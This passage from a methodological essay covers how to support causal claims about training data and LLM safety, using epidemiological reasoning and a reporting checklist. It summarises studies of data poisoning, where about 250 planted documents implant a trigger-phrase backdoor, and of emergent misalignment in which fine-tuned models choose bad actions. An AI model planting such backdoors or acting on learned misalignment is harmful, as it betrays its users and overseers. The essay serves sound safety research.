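| 1 | Correlation across released models | "Released models with X tend to have a higher ASR." | Developer, release date, amount of safety training |
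| 2 | Correlation across datasets used to fine-tune the same model | "Datasets with X tend to produce models with a higher ASR." | Topic, writer and other features of the data |
| 3 | One controlled change, with one run per version | "The model trained with X had a higher ASR than the one trained without it." | Luck in the training run, side effects of the change |
| 4 | A controlled change at several doses, with several seeds | "X raises the ASR of this model on this attack suite." | Side effects that grow with the dose, peculiarities of the model, attacks or grader |
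| 5 | The same result in several model families, with different attacks and graders, and a correct prediction for new models | "X makes models of these kinds less safe." | Differences in larger models or later training that nobody has tested |

At levels 1 and 2 nobody has changed X, so verbs such as "raises", "weakens" and "amplifies" are too strong. Level 2 is still better than level 1 because every copy starts from the same model.

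Matched controls bring a study to level 3. Domingues and colleagues found that harmful training answers moved models towards bad behaviour by 0.229 more than harmless answers to the same questions, averaged over behaviours, on a scale where 1 means that a model always misbehaves after training. The study's single run per combination is typical of level 3, but its eight base models bring it closer to level 5. Such a study can support the claim that harmful answers cause misbehaviour in general, but it is much weaker evidence that one of its datasets is worse than another.

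At level 4, a team might make 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training answers long, and train several models on each mixture. If length had no effect, the four average scores would have only a 1 in 24 chance of rising in the expected order. Testing several doses can also reveal that an effect doesn't grow steadily. Clarke and colleagues found more misalignment when a fifth of the training examples showed an assistant gaming its task than when all of them did. A test of only 0% and 100% would have missed most of the effect.

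Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code shows the difference between levels 4 and 5. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models from four families, using two seeds and a control trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned than their controls on both seeds, and three more did so on one seed. It would have been premature to make a claim about language models in general from GPT-4o alone.

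The count of two models with a consistent effect depends heavily on the significance threshold, though. On a scale from 0 to 10, Qwen3-235B was 1.02 points more misaligned than its control on one seed and 1.21 on the other, and both differences were significant. For Llama-3.1-70B the differences were 0.99 and 2.06. Llama's average effect was larger, but the 0.99 was not significant, so the paper doesn't include it in the count.

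These levels describe a study's design, but mistakes in carrying it out can cancel the advantage of a stronger design. A controlled experiment supports no causal claim if its grader misreads the answers of one of the two models. Conversely, a very large effect can make up for missing seeds, as it did in Guo's experiment with 100 Alpaca examples.

### What published guidelines cover

Existing proposals deal mostly with measurement. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Beyer and colleagues call for larger sets of harmful requests and ask researchers to test on all of them instead of a small subset. They also want papers to report details such as the system prompt. In their own test, one attack on a Llama model succeeded 77% of the time with a system prompt and 47% without one.

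Studies should compare attacks at equal effort or at equal success rates. Studies of defences should also report how often a model refuses harmless requests, because otherwise a dataset that taught a model to refuse everything would look like an excellent safety measure.

For grading, they recommend using several graders, sampling several answers to each prompt, and checking around 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. The manual check matters even when the compared models are closely related. In their large comparison, the two graders diverged even though all four models were versions of Mistral 7B, so a study that fine-tunes several copies of one model could have the same problem.

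Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, check that the quantities they compare are comparable and that the supposedly harmful requests are harmful, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack. They add that outsiders often can't repair a faulty comparison unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

A team could follow both sets of recommendations, establish that one model is less safe than another, and still not know whether training data is the reason. Chouldechova's comparison with clinical trials assumes that researchers assign patients to treatments at random, which would justify a causal conclusion, but developers don't assign safety training to models at random. A developer deciding what data to remove needs to know the cause, although a buyer who only wants the safer of two models does not.

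Beyer and colleagues also present the case against their own position. Graders are imperfect, but they are the only practical way to assess millions of answers, and they keep improving. Image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticised its standard metrics as biased, so flawed metrics may not hold a field back. This is a fair point about engineering, where later users soon discover whether a method works, but it is less reassuring for causal claims. If a company removes harmless data because of a mistaken study, nothing visibly goes wrong, so the company may never find out.

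### Experiments on pretraining

Pretraining is the most expensive stage to study, but some teams have deliberately changed pretraining data and measured the result. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether removing documents can keep a model from learning about biological threats. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model got all the data. For another, a keyword filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those used in a final training stage. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same amount.

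The filtered models learned much less about the topic. They also remained resistant to learning it through up to 10,000 steps of later fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The team saw no loss of knowledge on 53 unrelated subjects, which serve as a negative control because a general loss of ability would have shown up there too.

The team also found a flaw in its main test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so a model could do well without knowing the subject. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

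This is good evidence about knowledge, but it doesn't show that filtering makes models safer in general. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two other studies that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise facts because they come from few documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

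In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data describes so many badly behaved AI systems. To test this, they described a situation to the model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it a good and a bad course of action.

The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with some further training. A second model was trained without most text about AI. Two others were trained on data that included about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The team based these documents on 2,671 of its test questions and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any safety training.

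| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows give the best comparison because those two models trained on similar numbers of artificial documents about the same situations, and the documents differed mainly in how the AI behaved. Their results differ by 42 points on the questions with matching documents and by 34 points on the others. The baseline had no artificial documents, so comparing it with either model mixes the effect of the content with the effect of adding such documents at all.

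Each row comes from a single pretraining run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The paper's error bars cover only variation across eight ways of presenting the questions. A difference of 34 points is unlikely to be luck, but the rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, especially since there was no rise on the held-back questions. The team also added documents near the end of training to copies that shared the baseline's pretraining run. These changes had even larger effects, which luck in pretraining can't explain because the run was the same.

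After identical safety training, the model that had trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the baseline. When the team added such documents only late in training, some of the increase in bad choices persisted through the same safety training. A claim about this effect therefore has to state when the model trained on the documents and whether safety training followed.

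*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to level 5. It studies data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. The study tested whether the percentage or the number of planted documents matters.

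They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

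The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about equally well even though the percentage fell by a factor of more than 20, so its success depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text, at least in this range.

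The design rules out most rival explanations. The team set the number of poisoned documents and placed them at random, so no other property of the data could have determined how many a model got. Three seeds per combination showed how much the results varied by chance. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which requires no judgment about what counts as harmful.

The team then found the same pattern with a different planted behaviour in Pythia, a public family of models, and when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the Llama experiment, the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

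One thing missing from level 5 is an advance prediction for a model larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger datasets give attackers more places to plant documents. That argument is reasonable, but the experiment measured only how many documents attackers need. They did not test whether the planted behaviour survives realistic safety training after pretraining.

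A result may also depend on how people run the finished model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested models after further fine-tuning on harmless data. With ordinary sampling, the models were safest if safety training had started about 20% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam, a different method of generating answers, they were safest if it had started at the beginning. If a team had used only one method, its advice to developers would have depended on which one it chose.

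### What carries over from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long had to judge causes without being able to run experiments. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal: its strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose-response pattern, plausibility, coherence with known facts, and support from experiments and analogies. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, object to the common practice of teaching this list as a set of criteria, because Hill explicitly rejected hard-and-fast rules. He wanted researchers to ask whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

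Experiments are far easier with models than with people. Hill expected experiments to give the strongest support for a causal claim, but thought epidemiologists could use them only occasionally. Nobody can make randomly chosen people smoke for thirty years, for example. A team studying models can train any copy of a model on any dataset. It can even train the same starting model both with and without the suspected cause, a comparison that can't be made for a single smoker.

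In judging consistency, Hill gave more weight to similar results from different methods than to repetitions of one method. His example was a study that asks patients admitted for ulcer and hernia operations about recent family crises. Someone in a crisis may postpone a hernia operation but can't postpone treatment for a perforated ulcer, so every repetition would find more crises among the ulcer patients, even if crises don't cause ulcers. Ten studies of training data could similarly agree because they share one biased grader.

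A strong correlation is also useful evidence, but only after a search for confounders. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and Hill argued that any hidden factor strong enough to explain this should be easy to find. Someone who looked for such a factor behind the strong correlation with answer length in Pandey's study would have found the harmful content of two datasets.

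Hill also thought that a clear dose-response pattern greatly strengthens the evidence. Shimonovich and colleagues consider it less valuable, because confounding can easily produce one. Suppose that mathematics data weakens refusals and numbered steps have no effect. The share of numbered answers is 20% in conversation datasets, 50% in mixed datasets and 80% in mathematics datasets, and models trained on them have attack success rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The attack success rate rises linearly with the share of numbered answers, even though the mathematics data causes the whole increase. A team that sets the dose itself avoids this problem, although it still has to watch for side effects such as extra training text.

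Some of the other considerations are poor guides here. Plausibility doesn't help much, because researchers have blamed both unusually long and unusually short answers for the same damage. Specificity, where a cause has one particular effect, is rare in models, since a single dataset can change many behaviours. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest that negative controls may be more useful.

Reverse causation can occur among released models, even though each model is trained before it is tested. A developer that finds its models easy to jailbreak may add more safety data to the next version, and a survey might then find that models with more safety data are less safe.

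Hill also warned that "far too often we deduce 'no difference' from 'no significant difference'". Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to avoid emergent misalignment. In five of the seven cases where they found it, they could stop at a safe point after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. But they called a point safe if the model was not significantly more misaligned than its control, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

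### Cost, closed models and scale

Levels 4 and 5 take more computing than many teams have, most clearly for pretraining. Ten runs on each side of one comparison, at 20,000 processor-hours per run, would take 400,000 processor-hours. Askin and colleagues consider controlled tests of pretraining data computationally prohibitive at the scale natural language requires, which is one reason they used small models and artificial data.

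Some designs take much less computing than repeating a full training run. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added their documents during an extra one billion tokens of training at the end. Ten such runs would process less than 2% as much text as one full run. Souly and colleagues resumed training a public Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through. Repeating only a late stage can't show how much the results depend on chance in earlier stages, but it is much better than repeating nothing. Fine-tuning takes so little computing that lack of money is seldom a good reason to use a single seed.

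Beyer and colleagues include a similar defence of small test sets in their paper's opposing view. One common attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for a single request, so many academics can't test on thousands of requests. The paper also cites a convincing study of very successful attacks that used only 50 requests. This defence works for large effects. But when each team picks its own small subset, other teams have to rerun earlier methods to compare results fairly, which increases the total work for the field.

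A second objection is that the most important models are closed. Outsiders can't retrain them on different data and usually don't know what data their developers used, so for pretraining they can rarely get beyond level 1, though developers can. Some companies do let customers fine-tune closed models. Schreiber and Goldstein used this access to vary the learning rate for GPT-4o and found that 0.03 times the original rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the model's performance on the task. The company may add hidden safety measures, as Fraser's team suspected with GPT-4o mini. If it adds the same measures to both versions, comparing them is still fair, but the result reflects the combined effect of the data and the hidden measures.

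Small models may also behave differently from large ones, but the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents worked across a twentyfold range of model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of +0.67 between size and misalignment across their 13 models. They cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters in which larger models were somewhat less misaligned, although that result was not statistically significant.

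Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about size is only a correlation across released models. The models came from different developers, and the team chose a separate learning rate for each, so size may not be the cause. It would be more convincing to measure an effect at three or more sizes, predict its strength in a larger model, and test the prediction. Until someone does this, a claim based on small models should state their size.

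### Acting before the evidence is strong

Safety researchers may argue that they shouldn't wait for level 5, because missing a real hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. Hill would have agreed when it comes to action. The right standard depends on what happens if the conclusion is wrong. Hill thought that slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but that making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy required very strong evidence.

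A simple calculation makes this precise. If p is the probability that X is harmful, H the harm that removing X would then prevent, and C the cost of removing it, a developer should act when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

Suppose preventing the harm is worth 20 units. If removing the data loses 1 unit of value, the developer should remove it when p, the probability that the data causes the harm, is above 5%. If removal loses 15 units, p has to be above 75%. Phillips and Goodman similarly argue that a 50-50 chance of harm might be enough to ban a chemical that is easy to replace. They criticise precautionary rules that demand restrictions until someone proves there is no harm, because such rules ignore what people already know.

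False alarms often do little damage, as people who argue from precaution assume, but *Deep Ignorance* discusses studies in which filtering out harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack. A developer that acts on a mistaken claim may also stop looking for the real cause.

Researchers should describe a weak finding as weak even when it justifies action. If they overstate the evidence because the stakes are high, and the developer also lowers its threshold for action for the same reason, the stakes count twice in the decision.

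### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, including the models, training stage and attacks it covers | Wording that goes beyond the evidence |
| Every known difference between the compared versions, including length, writer, training steps and system prompt | Confounding |
| The number of independent datasets and training runs, with a score for each run | Pseudoreplication and results that depend on one lucky run |
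| Success rates for each type of attack, with the number of tries per request and the model used to tune the attack | A choice of attacks that settles the result |
| How often each model refuses harmless requests or gives incoherent answers | Mistaking blanket refusal or lost ability for safety |
| The grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each version, from blind human labels | Differential grader error |
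| Every test the team ran, and which ones it planned in advance | False findings from many tests |
| Results on a model that played no part in developing the hypothesis | A finding that holds for only one model |
| All prompts, answers and grades, wherever they are safe to share | Mistakes that nobody can find or correct later |

A small laboratory can cover the essentials with 14 fine-tuning runs. It makes two versions of one dataset that differ only in X and uses the same number of training steps for both. It trains five copies of a main model on each version, then one copy of a model from each of two other families on each version. If each run takes four processors for four hours, the total is 224 processor hours, about 1% of one pretraining run in Tice's study. If runs vary as much as in Fraser's noisiest case, five runs per version are enough to detect a difference of about eight points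 in the main model.

The laboratory should test every model on plain requests and at least two types of attack, with the same number of tries. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each answer should label 100 answers from each version. That is too few to correct a difference of five points, but it would usually reveal a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers from one version and 20% from the other. If the difference remains, the laboratory can write that X raised the attack success rate of its main model on these attacks, and report whether the other two models changed in the same direction.
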